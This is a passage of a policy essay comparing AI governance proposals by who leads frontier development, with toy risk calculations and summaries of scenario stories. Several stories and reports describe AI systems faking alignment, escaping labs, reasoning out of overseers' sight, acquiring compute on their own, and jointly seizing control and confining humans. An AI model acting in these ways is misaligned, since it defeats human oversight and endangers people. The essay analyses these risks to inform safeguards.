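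Aschenbrenner would reply that nobody checks the government's nuclear weapons by giving private companies their own. That is true, but nuclear weapons, unlike advanced AI, can't replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. In Situational Awareness, he also expects training to cost so much that there will be only two or three leading developers, with open models a couple of years behind. The alternative to the Project is therefore two or three companies, which a government could regulate more easily than many.

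Changing the leader can also favour concentration. A single leader who was as careful as the one in the first example, and whose power was as hard to abuse as that of the many builders, would have a total risk of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.19. Hadshar and Davidson's tentative preference for several projects would not hold with such a leader. They might well agree, since they think good management matters more than the number of projects.

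| Verdict | New leader | Does the verdict survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: merge the American companies under the government | The committee from AI 2027 | No, except for the case for strong security |
| Situational Awareness: merge the American companies under the government | A company with government-grade security | The case for public authority survives, but the case for a merger is much weaker |
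| AI 2027: concentration is dangerous | A government that courts and Congress can overrule | Partly, because the leader could still misjudge its AI |
| Intelsat design: one project with shared ownership | A United States that ignores treaties and courts | Only if the allies can physically stop it |
| Hadshar and Davidson: probably several projects | One careful project that outsiders can restrain | No |
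| MAGIC: one laboratory and a worldwide ban | One government in place of the member states | It could still pause, but other countries would have little reason to obey the ban |
| Plan A: many companies under a US–China deal | An American government that abuses its power at home | The limits on racing could survive, but Americans would have little extra protection |

### When pace and concentration vary separately

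Aschenbrenner allows that regulation might be enough if AI developed more slowly, so his verdict depends on a fast intelligence explosion as well as on who leads. Most of the other documents also judge the two together. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* separates speed from leadership, using scenarios that vary whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

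Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tell the five stories in full in *Advanced AI*, with two endings each. The Centre for Future Generations built the stories from nine yes-or-no questions, discarding any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One question is whether any developer is at least a year ahead, regardless of whether that developer is a company, a government or a group of states.

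| Scenario | Who builds the most advanced AI | What separates the two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many developers, some of them releasing open models | Whether one last enormous training run disappoints, or leads to capable agents that criminals can copy |
| Big AI | Three American companies with about 85% of the market | Whether the companies threaten governments that depend on them |
| Diplomacy | American and Chinese companies under government limits | Whether researchers learn to detect deception by an AI |
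| Arms Race | Secret national projects in the United States and China | Whether a crisis over Taiwan becomes a war or a truce |
| Take-off | Companies with government backing, some of which release powerful open models | Whether the AIs were only pretending to be aligned |

In all five scenarios, mostly the same actors lead in both endings. In the better ending of Diplomacy, researchers find a reliable way to detect when a model is being deceptive, and countries then agree to license advanced AI. In the worse ending, companies adopt models that no longer reason in readable text, alignment research falls behind, and the two governments start relaxing their agreement. Better leaders might have refused to adopt those models, but they couldn't have guaranteed that researchers would find a way to detect deception.

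Big AI suggests that abuse of power requires neither a monopoly nor a superintelligence. In its darker ending, AI agents still need human supervision and three companies share the market. The companies don't restrain each other on regulation, because they all want less of it. When the European Union tries to limit how they use data, they jointly threaten to withdraw their services, and the EU weakens its rules. Later they play American states off against one another.

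The Arms Race puts governments in charge and goes badly. The American project is so secret that only about 200 people know its purpose, yet Chinese spies steal a company's models shortly before the government's secure data centres are ready. The United States later refuses a Chinese offer to pause because it can't verify that China would comply. A more accountable government might have refused for the same reason.

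In the worse ending of Take-off, the world has many advanced AIs with different goals, but this diffusion doesn't protect people because nearly all of the AIs are misaligned. To avoid fighting one another, they design a joint successor, which confines the surviving humans to comfortable reserves.

These stories are weak evidence about what will happen. The Centre for Future Generations gave them no probabilities and chose them partly for their variety. It also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, though it accepts that these are plausible, so diffusion looks more dangerous than it would in a fair sample. Some of the stories already differ from real events. In the Plateau, progress has nearly stopped by late 2026, whereas in reality AI writes most of Anthropic's code. In Diplomacy, an AI's escape leads the President to ask for a pause on new releases and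 dozens of governments to fund alignment research. The real escapes at OpenAI in 2026 led to two company pauses and a voluntary accord.

### Advice that suits any leader

Some safeguards are worth having whoever leads. Better protection for model weights is the clearest example, since theft would leave no one able to choose the leader. Two others are requiring more than one person to approve the instructions an AI obeys and letting auditors look for secret loyalties. A dishonest leader would then have to deceive more people, and the checks would delay an honest one only slightly.

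Any leader can also misread evidence, so outsiders should be able to see it and object. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had detected and contained the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI, the leading company, connected it with tests of its own AI. By then, Hugging Face had also told the police. Deciding in advance which warning signs will stop a training run would help too, because a committee trying to protect a lead will find reasons to call each sign inconclusive.

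Suppose these measures together cut *m* by 0.02 and *a* by 0.03. The single leader's total risk falls from 0.235 to about 0.19, and the many builders' total risk falls from 0.2875 to about 0.245. Both improve by a little over four percentage points, so people who disagree about concentration can support the same measures. Tools for verifying an international slowdown also belong on the list, because a careful leader can use them to make a deal and other countries can use them to check a careless leader.

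These measures can conflict, since wider access to a model gives spies more targets. The safeguards also have to be in place before the leader is powerful enough to ignore them.

### When the leader isn't what decides

If alignment is very hard, changing the leader helps too little. Suppose *m* is 0.60 for one careful leader and 0.70 for many builders, with *a* at 0.10 and 0.05 as before. The totals are 0.64 and about 0.72. One leader is still better, but the sensible choice is not to build the AI yet, as Scher and colleagues argue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, moved some way towards this view in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball described a further danger, "self-sovereign"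 agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Replacing the head of the company that made such agents would not make them accountable.

If alignment is easy, the verdict reverses and many builders are safer than a single leader, even though the single leader is no less accountable than before. With *m* at 0.03 for one leader and 0.05 for many, and the same values of *a* as before, the totals are about 0.13 and 0.10 respectively. This reversal helps explain MacAskill's growing doubts about a monopoly.

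If one stolen copy of a model could help someone kill millions of people, even a reader who distrusts every possible leader has a strong reason to prefer concentration or a halt.

A close rival can also make a good leader behave like a bad one. Experts told Fortune that no company could credibly slow down alone, and a national project would face the same problem with China. Plan A addresses this with a deal that slows everyone down. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. With that much time, even a mediocre leader might notice and correct its mistakes, though only while the deal lasted.
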